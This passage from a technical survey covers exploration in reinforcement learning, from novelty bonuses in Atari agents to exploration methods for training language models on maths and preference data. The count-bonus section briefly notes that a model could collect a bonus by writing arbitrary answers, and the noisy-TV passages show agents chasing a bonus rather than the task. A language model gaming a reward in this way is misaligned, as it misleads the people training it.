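The coefficient does not make learning computationally easy. The agent has to find the best distribution over policies against the worst-case model, and no fast method for this is known in general. For problems such as linear Bellman completeness, the coefficient can explain why few samples are enough without giving a usable algorithm.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these comparisons assume that a mistake can lose only a limited amount of reward. In an episodic process, even the worst action lowers the reward of only one episode. In a process that never restarts, some states may be impossible to leave. The diameter in UCRL2's regret bound is then infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

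Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.9 per day from a safe routine. It has never pressed a certain button, which has a 1% chance of raising its reward to 1 per day forever and a 99% chance of destroying the robot. An optimistic agent whose confidence set includes the good outcome presses the button immediately. An agent that draws a new model from the posterior each day has a 1% chance of pressing it each day. It learns nothing by waiting, so this probability never falls, and it has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 100 days. The Bayes-optimal agent never presses it, because the expected reward after pressing is only 0.01 per day. An agent that seeks information for its own sake would be no safer, since pressing the button immediately reveals what it does.

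Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in 2021 that this danger comes from the goal itself, not from any particular way of exploring. They considered agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing neglected actions, because in some possible environment one of them has become worthwhile. They proved that the agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated unless its prospects come close to the best conceivable ones.

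Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor eventually. In a small simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents designed to be optimal everywhere.

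## Approximate bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions. One standard method, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes recent screens of a video game as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. The network keeps no counts, and computing an exact confidence set for its weights is impractical. Practitioners therefore use substitutes that are quick to compute, but each loses part of the argument that optimism is reliable in small problems.

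Most of the evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of about 60 Atari 2600 games. The usual test of exploration is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and avoids traps across the 24 rooms of the first level. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward in this game only about once every half a million steps.

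### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a count from a density model, which estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for an image, and $\rho'$ its probability for the same image after training on it once more. If the model simply recorded frequencies, an image seen $N$ times out of $n$ would have a probability of $N/n$ before and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ after. Bellemare and colleagues apply the same two equations to any density model:

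$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat N = \rho\,\hat n$. Putting this into the second gives $\hat n = (1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$, so the pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Suppose the agent sees a familiar room from a slightly new position, and training on the image raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.012. The pseudo-count is 4.9, although the agent has never seen that exact image. If training on an image of a new room raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count is only 0.05. The bonus in the Atari experiments was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is about 0.02 for the first image and 0.20 for the second.

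A true count of $n$ limits the likely error in an average to about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A pseudo-count has no such guarantee, because it depends on how fast the density model learns. Suppose the model moves its probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new image. The formula then gives a total pseudo-count of $\hat n = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, whatever the agent has seen. With $\alpha = 0.001$, this total stays at 999 even after a billion images, so the bonuses never fade. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a neural network as the density model, notes that the theory requires the learning rate to decay over time.

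Another weakness is that a density model groups images by appearance. It treats two screens that differ only in a small key icon as almost the same, even if the key opens the only way out. A 2017 method that Amin and colleagues describe applies the density model to features instead, which helps only if the features capture such differences.

Pseudo-counts have one advantage over some earlier "curiosity" rewards, which were based on how much each observation improved the agent's model. Bellemare and colleagues prove that one such reward, information gain, is at most $1/\hat N$ for a broad class of density models. Kolter and Ng had shown in 2009 that bonuses of this size cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour even in tabular problems, because they shrink faster than the error in an average. The effect of optimistic initial values also shrinks faster than this error.

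### Hashed counts

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, keep actual counts but group similar states. Their simplest method multiplies a vector describing the state by a random matrix and records only the sign of each entry in the result. The signs form a binary code $\phi(s)$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}$, where $n(\phi(s))$ is the number of visits to states with that code.

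Each sign in the code shows which side of a random plane the state lies on, so similar states usually share a code. With 64 signs, two states whose vectors are one degree apart share a code 70% of the time, compared with 3% at ten degrees apart. Adding more signs makes the groups of states that share a code smaller.

Hashing gives exact counts for groups of states, not for individual states. A group's count can be high even if the agent has never seen the one state in it that leads to a reward. Results therefore depend on how the states are grouped. On Montezuma's Revenge, hashing raw pixels scored 0, hashing codes learned by a neural network scored 75, and hashing a hand-designed summary of the screen scored 238. On Frostbite, the learned codes raised the score from 2,869 to 5,214.

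### Prediction error and the noisy screen

An agent can base its bonus on how badly a network predicts what happens next, instead of on counts. The error tends to be large in unfamiliar places and to shrink with experience. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested such a bonus on 14 Atari games and found much faster learning than with $\varepsilon$-greedy choice. But the bonus lowered the score on Q\*bert, where the predictor could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game and gave almost every state a similar bonus.

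Prediction errors can also come from chance. If a television shows random noise, no amount of training makes the next image predictable, so an agent that seeks prediction errors can watch the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent with a next-state prediction bonus learned to go back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The version of the game used sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near the boundary between the rooms, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so the prediction error that earned the bonus never went away.

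Their own method, random network distillation (RND), changes what the agent predicts. It uses two networks:

- The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers.
- The predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has seen.

The bonus is the squared error $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$ between the predictor $\hat f$ and the target $f$ on the current observation $x$. The target is a deterministic function of $x$, and the predictor can be large enough to represent it exactly. The error therefore comes mostly from a lack of training examples similar to $x$, though imperfect training can also contribute.

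RND has no regret guarantee. How quickly its bonus fades depends on how the predictor generalises, which has no guaranteed relation to the error in the agent's value estimates. A predictor that generalised perfectly would give no bonus, even in states the agent had never visited. In a test on handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues found that predictors trained in the ordinary way do not generalise this far.

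### Novelty and optimism

The noisy screen shows why a novelty bonus differs from an optimistic value estimate. Suppose an agent has watched the screen for 10,000 steps without reward, and there is a door it has never opened. The error in predicting the next image is still as large as it was at the start. Counting exact images doesn't help, because every image is new. RND's bonus fades only if its predictor learns to treat all noise images alike.

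An optimistic agent judges watching the noise only by how much reward it could still bring. If the agent treats the noise images as equivalent, its uncertainty about the average reward has fallen to about a hundredth of what it was after one step. The door might still lead to something valuable, so the agent opens it. In a Block MDP, the noise images would all be observations of the same hidden state.

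However, optimism alone does not solve the problem. An agent that stores each image as a separate state cannot rule out that the next one will lead to reward, so it also keeps watching. To stop, it needs a basis for treating the images as similar in value.

A novelty bonus can also stay high after the agent has learned to earn reward. Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such situations may stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

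### The uncertainty Bellman equation

A more direct approach is to estimate the uncertainty in the values themselves. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, do this with a recursion for variance:

$$u_h(s,a) = \nu_h(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi_h(a' \mid s')\, \bar P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, u_{h+1}(s',a').$$

Here $\nu_h$ is the local uncertainty, which comes from the reward and transition at this step, and $\bar P_h$ is the average transition probability under the agent's posterior. The equation has the same form as the one for values, so a network can learn $u$ the same way it learns $Q$.

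The recursion adds variances, so it avoids the excess optimism of separate bonuses. On the 100-step road from the previous section, it gives the correct uncertainty of 0.2, whereas separate bonuses give 2.0.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that $u$ is at least the true posterior variance of the action value if the policy is fixed, rewards are bounded and the agent never returns to a state within an episode. Their Atari agent violates these conditions. Its policy keeps changing, and it estimates local uncertainty with the linear-bandit formula $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, treating the network's last layer as if its features were fixed. They describe this version as "firmly in the territory of heuristic".

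The agent adds random noise of scale $\sqrt{u}$ to each action value and picks the action with the highest total. The table compares this agent with two alternatives on 57 games after 200 million frames. A score of 100% equals an expert human's score.

| Method | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with $\varepsilon$-greedy choice | 79% | 21 |
| DQN with the local uncertainty as a reward bonus | 77% | 24 |
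| DQN with the uncertainty equation, one-step updates | 95% | 26 |
| DQN with the uncertainty equation, 150-step updates | 126% | 35 |

The methods in the second and third rows use the same measure of local uncertainty, so the comparison suggests that how an agent carries uncertainty back through time matters, as well as how it measures that uncertainty. The evidence is limited because each method had only three runs per game and the scores are the best from any evaluation during training.

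### Bootstrapped DQN

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several estimates disagree. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gives one network several outputs, called heads, each with its own estimate of the action values. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the procedure. The heads start with different random weights, and a random mask determines which of them train on each transition. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random, and until the episode ends it takes the actions with the highest values by that head's estimates.

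This is a neural-network version of randomised value functions. As in PSRL, keeping one sample for a whole episode lets the agent pursue a distant goal.

Posterior sampling has a guarantee because the sampled model and the true process have the same distribution given the data. Ten heads trained by gradient descent lack this property. If their training data contain no rewards, they may all predict that there are none to find. A later version adds a fixed random function to each head to keep their predictions different where data are scarce. The heads also varied less than the name suggests, because the original Atari version trained all of them on the same data and only their weights differed.

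### The first visit

Most of the bonuses above share a flaw: they give no bonus to an action the agent has never tried. A deep agent usually computes the bonus after a transition and adds it to the reward, and an untried action has produced no transition. MBIE-EB, the tabular method they descend from, avoids this flaw because it plans with a table that lists every action, so it can give an untried action the largest bonus of all.

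Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors and no rewards, and its initial value estimate for each door is zero. It goes through the left door and gets a novelty bonus, which raises that door's estimated value above zero while the right door's stays at zero. The left door's bonus shrinks with each visit but stays positive, so a greedy agent keeps choosing the left door and never tries the right one.

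In practice, agents escape through random actions or because training on one action changes the network's estimates for others. Tang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their method still needs uninformed exploration at the start.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by adding a bonus to the value of each action when the agent chooses. Their method, VBE, starts with several fixed random networks $f_i(s,a)$. For each one, it invents the reward

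$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent's ordinary value estimates favour in the next state. When these rewards are added up along a path, each $-\gamma f_i(s',a')$ cancels the first term of the next reward. Only $f_i(s,a)$ is left, so $f_i$ is exactly the value function for the invented reward. A second network $\hat f_i$ tries to learn this value function from experience, and the agent chooses the action with the highest

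$$Q(s,a) + c \max_i \left|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\right|.$$

The agent can compute the correct output, $f_i$, so it can measure the error for any action, including one it has never tried. At the start, $\hat f_i$ and $f_i$ are unrelated, so the error is usually large.

The invented rewards also pass uncertainty back to earlier actions. Suppose an action always leads to a state where the favoured next action has an error of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first action keeps an error of 0.99, however often the agent tries it, until the agent learns more about the next state. Training $\hat f_i$ to copy $f_i$ directly would lose this effect. But errors pass back only through favoured actions, so an untried action that looks bad may have no influence on earlier choices.

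Wahab and colleagues tested exploration without rewards in a version of the boat game on a 50-by-50 grid. VBE visited all 1,275 reachable cells within 10,000 episodes, even with a single random network. RND, bootstrapped DQN and the other methods they compared did not.

Their proof of optimism covers only the initial values. For any given state and action, a large enough $c$ puts the initial value above a chosen level with high probability. They do not call the result an upper confidence bound, because it may not be one. The bonuses shrank to zero in their experiments, but no theory they know of guarantees this while the policy is changing.

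### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

RND raised the average score to 8,152 in 2018, compared with 4,753 for an average human. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus based on predicting the next state. The best RND agent often found 22 rooms, and one run found all 24 and scored 17,500. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

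RND agents trained only on the novelty bonus, without the game's own rewards, still found more than half the rooms. Seeking novelty also tends to raise the score in this game, because reaching new rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors, which earn points.

RND did much worse when it had to give up an immediate reward for a later one. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys instead of using them on doors that would reward it immediately. Burda and colleagues report that their agent did this only rarely, by luck. RND also found no positive rewards in Pitfall!, and in Private Eye it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571.

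### Results across the whole suite

These scores came from agents with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so they do not isolate the bonus's contribution. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, combined each bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard, and then trained the agents on 60 games for 200 million frames each.

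The table shows their final scores on four games that researchers had classed as hard to explore and two easy ones. The prediction bonus measures errors in predicting learned features of the next state. Noisy networks use no bonus and explore by adding random noise to their weights.

| Game | $\varepsilon$-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | Prediction bonus | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
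| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Asterix (easy) | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Space Invaders (easy) | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

The bonuses made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge and little or none in other games. RND scored higher than $\varepsilon$-greedy in 25 of the 60 games, many of them by small margins, while noisy networks scored higher than $\varepsilon$-greedy in 44.

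Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations. Tuning RND and one of the pseudo-count methods on five other games improved their scores mainly on those games. On the hard games, training for a billion frames helped only RND, and only on Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that a stronger learning algorithm may make the bonuses redundant. Rainbow replays surprising transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus that leads the agent back to it.

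The comparison isolates the bonus but leaves out changes that its inventors considered important. For example, the original RND agent estimated novelty and game reward separately and kept counting future novelty past the end of a game. The results therefore leave open whether the complete RND agent is better than $\varepsilon$-greedy choice, but they do show that a good score on one game is poor evidence that a bonus works.

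### Agent57 and later results

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. The agent's bonus multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with others from the same episode, and the other uses RND to measure novelty across all of training.

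Never Give Up, an earlier agent with the same bonus, did well on hard games but played Surround about as badly as a random policy. It learned a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely greedy, but gave each the same share of the experience. Agent57 treats its 32 policies as the arms of a bandit and chooses one for each episode with a variant of the UCB rule that uses only recent episodes, because the policies keep improving. With only 32 arms and a score after each episode, optimism takes little computation and is well understood. Choosing policies this way lets the agent explore less in games where exploration does not help.

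Agent57's published results use 90 billion frames per game, or about 48 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a successor, MEME, that reached human level with about 200 times less experience. After a billion frames of the game Alien, Agent57 had scored 3,094 and MEME 83,683, though Agent57 eventually reached a higher score of 252,890.

Human-level scores on these games are therefore already known to be possible. The 2026 work on VBE has the more practical aim of finding a directed exploration method simple enough to replace $\varepsilon$-greedy choice, which Wahab and colleagues say most researchers still use. On six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each, VBE did better than bootstrapped DQN on every game but only about as well as RND overall. No method did well on Private Eye. VBE clearly outperformed RND in small test problems, but that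 advantage has not yet carried over to Atari, and the six games did not include Montezuma's Revenge.

### Whether networks escape the hardness results

The hardness proofs cover every polynomial-time algorithm, including training a neural network for a polynomial number of steps, so they also apply to approximate bonuses. The Atari results are possible because these games are not worst cases.

In the satisfiability game, 100 variables give about $10^{30}$ assignments, so almost every flip of a variable leads to one the agent has never seen. Novelty therefore does not distinguish a correct flip from a wrong one. In the guessing game with encrypted images, any fast algorithm would rate the images after right and wrong guesses as equally unfamiliar. RND would not help there, because its target network is a fast computation on the image.

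Atari games have structure that makes exploration easier. Similar screens usually call for similar actions, and an unfamiliar screen is often a sign of progress. Agent57 later passed the human benchmark on Pitfall! and Private Eye using RND as part of its bonus, so the failures of the early bonuses are not evidence of computational hardness.

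## Exploration bonuses in training language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model already trained on a vast amount of text, so most of what it tries is at least sensible, unlike the first moves of an Atari agent. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from people who choose the better of two responses.

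A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens. An optimistic rule has to find the response with the highest sum of estimated reward and bonus, but no computer can list all the responses. Treating each token as a separate action makes each choice manageable, but almost every partial response is new, so simple counts are useless. In practice, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration comes mainly from the randomness with which the model picks tokens.

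### Why ordinary training sharpens

A standard training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the score

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If every response in the group is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight responses per group, a type of solution that the model produces 30% of the time appears in 94% of groups, while one it produces 0.1% of the time appears in 0.8%. Training therefore mostly reinforces what the model already does fairly often, which researchers call sharpening.

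The usual measure of this effect is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Sharpening raises pass@1, but for large $k$ the trained model can do worse than the base model.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that the loss of diversity begins during training. They compared GRPO with drawing the same number of responses from the base model. GRPO solved training questions faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. On questions it had not yet solved, the GRPO-trained model also produced fewer distinct answers than the base model, even though it had received no reward on those questions. The tendency to settle on one answer had spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones.

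### Exploratory preference optimisation

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, found a way to apply global optimism to language models by adding one term to an existing training method. The method, called XPO, aims to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

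where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. A small $\beta$ lets the trained model move further. The policy $\pi^*$ that maximises this objective satisfies

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the highest value of the objective for that prompt. The equation also works in reverse, so any policy implies a set of rewards for which it would be optimal.

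Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that XPO modifies, uses this to learn from comparisons. If people preferred response $y_+$ to $y_-$, the preference loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between the two implied rewards, since $V(x)$ cancels. The loss is small when the policy implies a clearly higher reward for the preferred response.

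The online version of DPO samples two responses from the current model, collects a preference, retrains and repeats. It has no exploration bonus, and Xie and colleagues prove that it can fail even when only two responses exist. If the base model rarely gives the better response, there is a fixed chance that every policy from the first $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

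XPO instead compares a response from the current model with one from the base model, and minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) + \text{the sum of the preference losses},$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the base model's responses from earlier rounds and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The first term makes those typical responses less likely. By the equation above, $V = r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so lowering the probability of a response without changing its implied reward raises the implied value of the prompt. The term therefore favours policies that promise a high value at the start, as global optimism requires, while the preference losses keep them consistent with the data.

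For example, suppose the base model gives response A with probability 0.99 and response B with probability 0.01. Let A's reward be 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that gives each response half the time then implies a value of 0.57 for the prompt and a reward of 0.96 for B. If the data include few comparisons involving B, this policy fits them almost as well as any other, and the optimistic term favours it. The model then samples B often. If people keep preferring A, the preference losses grow until they outweigh the optimistic term.

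With $N$ candidate policies, one of which is optimal, XPO's best policy after $T$ rounds falls short by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \ln N}{T}},$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards. The number $C_{\text{cov}}$, called coverability, compares the candidate policies with the best single distribution for sampling responses. It is the largest factor by which any candidate makes a response more likely than that distribution does. With two responses it is at most 2, however rarely the base model gives the better one.

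The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the objective in every round. Nobody has shown how to do this quickly. The optimistic term makes the problem non-convex even in a simple model where the log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks. Ordinary DPO also most needs help with exploration when $\beta$ is small. Engineers can still run gradient descent on the objective, but the guarantee no longer applies.

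Xie and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. After three rounds, XPO scored 27.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9 for the same procedure without the optimistic term. On AlpacaEval 2, the scores were 29.4 and 27.3. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the improvements could be due to chance.

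### Coverage by the base model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of reward labels a learner needs from the number of responses it has to generate. In their framework, the learner can find responses only by sampling from a model, and each sample has unit cost, like a call to the regression oracle in the work on Block MDPs. They measure the base model's coverage by

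$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is roughly the number of responses the base model has to produce before a good one turns up by chance.

In the worst case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, a learner provably must either collect labels for a constant fraction of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text, or draw at least about $\min\{C, e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$ samples.

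In the proof, only one response is good, and the learner does not know which. The learner may sample from the base model or from a version of it that favours certain features. Favouring features helps only if they point almost exactly towards the good response, and searching for that direction takes time exponential in the number of features. The learner can instead sample from the base model until the good response appears. The theorem concerns the number of samples, so it does not depend on any assumption about how hard 3-SAT is.

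Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that good coverage is also enough when rewards are linear in $d$ known features. It has two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for rewards only when the difference between a pair's features has a large linear-bandit bonus, meaning that the pairs already labelled say little about it.
2. It repeatedly fits a reward function, draws more responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the bonus is still large, it treats the estimated difference in reward as zero.

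The algorithm computes bonuses only for responses that the base model has produced, instead of searching all possible responses for the largest bonus. For small errors $\varepsilon$, it needs about $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels regardless of coverage, while the number of samples grows in proportion to $C$.

### One in a thousand and one in a billion

Suppose one good response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.04$. If the base model gives the good response with probability 1 in 1,000, then $C$ is about 1,000. If the probability is 1 in a billion, $C$ is about a billion, because the best policy still gives that response 99% of the time.

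At 100 responses per second, the base model needs 10 seconds on average to produce the first response and 116 days to produce the second. SpannerSampling has the same bound on the number of labels in both cases. A bonus can reduce the number of responses someone has to check, but in the worst case it cannot make the base model produce the rare response sooner.

A rare response is easier to find if each of its parts is common. A solution with 30 steps, each of which the base model gets right half the time, has a probability of about 1 in a billion. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that goes back to partial responses and explores one step at a time. Its running time depends on the coverage of a single step, which is 2 in this example. The algorithm would not help if one essential step had a probability of 1 in a billion. Its guarantee also requires the best policy to be a simple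 function of known features at every step, a condition that can fail even when rewards are linear. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept.

Assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can be fast while using few labels, even with good coverage, if it explores only with responses drawn directly from a trained policy of the simple linear form. The result covered every such method, whatever its training objective, so they concluded that XPO has no fast implementation in that setting. It did not cover SpannerSampling, which filters responses after sampling them. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT has since refuted the hypothesis. A weaker assumption may be enough to recover the result, but until someone shows this, the question is open again.

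### Counting final answers

Maths problems offer a way to use counts after all. Millions of different solutions can end in the same few answers, and Song and colleagues found that their models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples. They add a bonus to the reward based on $N(x,a)$, the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

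They train only the reasoning on this signal, not the final answer, so that the model can't collect the bonus by writing arbitrary answers after the same reasoning.

This plain version solved more training questions than GRPO but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because a maths checker's rewards are never noisy. In a bandit, the bonus accounts for the error in estimating an average from noisy rewards. Once a maths checker has marked an answer wrong, the model learns nothing more about that answer by giving it again, yet the bonus still rewards repeating it.

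They tried two remedies. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer's bonus is positive for its first three appearances and negative after the fourth. The second penalises each answer according to how many other responses in the same group share it, regardless of how often it appeared before.

The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 percentages at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, were trained on maths questions from either MATH or the harder DAPO set. The test questions came from MATH and two American competitions.

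| Model and training set | GRPO | Plain count bonus | Bonus minus a constant | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 23.3 / 42.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 / 36.2 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 / 58.0 | 39.2 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

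The repetition penalty has the highest pass@32 in every row. But GRPO's scores fall late in training, and when each method is evaluated at its best checkpoint, the penalty's pass@32 is within half a point of GRPO's in all four settings. Most of the penalty's pass@32 advantage therefore comes from avoiding a decline that stopping earlier would also avoid. The gain in pass@1 is more robust, since subtracting a constant still raises it by 1.0 to 2.5 points at the best checkpoint.

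Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts. The model solved more of these questions during training with their bonuses than with GRPO. However, training on these questions did not meaningfully improve performance on the test questions with any method.

### Novelty in the model's hidden states

Counting answers does not work for proofs or programs, because two of them rarely match exactly. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) instead compare responses by the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next token. They average the hidden states over the response and compress the result into a vector $h$ with 512 entries. The bonus is $h^\top\Lambda^{-1}h$, which is the square of the linear-bandit bonus up to a constant factor.

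They first tested the bonus without training. The model generated a large pool of responses, usually 6,400 per question, and a checker evaluated them in the order set by the bonus. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient than a random order on four sets of maths and coding problems. Weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states are less informative.

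The same method worked well on protein sequences, where a real check requires laboratory work. Using predicted structure in place of that check, the method cut the average number of sequences checked before finding a plausible one from 240 to 7. The model still had to generate 2,048 sequences for each prompt.

Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus to GRPO's reward and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with the base model, ordinary GRPO and Unlikeliness, which gives larger rewards to correct responses to which the current model assigns low probability. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the model trained with the bonus solved as many questions in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. With many attempts, the GRPO model did worse than the base model, while the model trained with the bonus matched or beat the base model. The bonus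 was less useful with few attempts, and on AIME it did slightly worse than Unlikeliness until about 64 attempts.

During training, $\Lambda$ includes only the other responses in the current group. The bonus therefore rewards a response for differing from them, and it doesn't shrink as the model gathers data on a question. Song and colleagues' repetition penalty has the same property. Neither measures what the model has yet to learn, so the regret guarantees for linear bandits do not apply.

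### Entropy bonuses

A simpler way to encourage variety is to reward randomness itself. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

to the reward at each token, where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists five groups that have used such bonuses in training on checkable answers. There is some reason to expect them to help, since researchers have observed that entropy is often high at critical steps in the reasoning.

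But entropy does not measure uncertainty about reward. If a model has learned that "so" and "therefore" work equally well, it receives an entropy bonus of 0.69 every time it chooses between them at random, even after a million tries. A count-based bonus would have shrunk by a factor of 1,000 by then. A model that is certain of a wrong answer receives no entropy bonus, although it most needs to explore. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes the same flaw, a form of the noisy-TV problem, in bonuses for prediction errors.

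Two results support the distinction. After 400 training steps on DAPO questions, Song and colleagues measured an average entropy per token of 0.095 for Qwen trained with GRPO and 0.100 with the count bonus minus a constant, a difference well within the variation between runs. The bonus had still led the model to solve more questions. Tuyls and colleagues found that their bonus stopped helping when they made the base model's sampling much more random. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being any more likely to be correct.

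Neither group trained a model with an entropy bonus for comparison, so their experiments do not show that bonuses based on counts or hidden states work better than a well-tuned entropy bonus.

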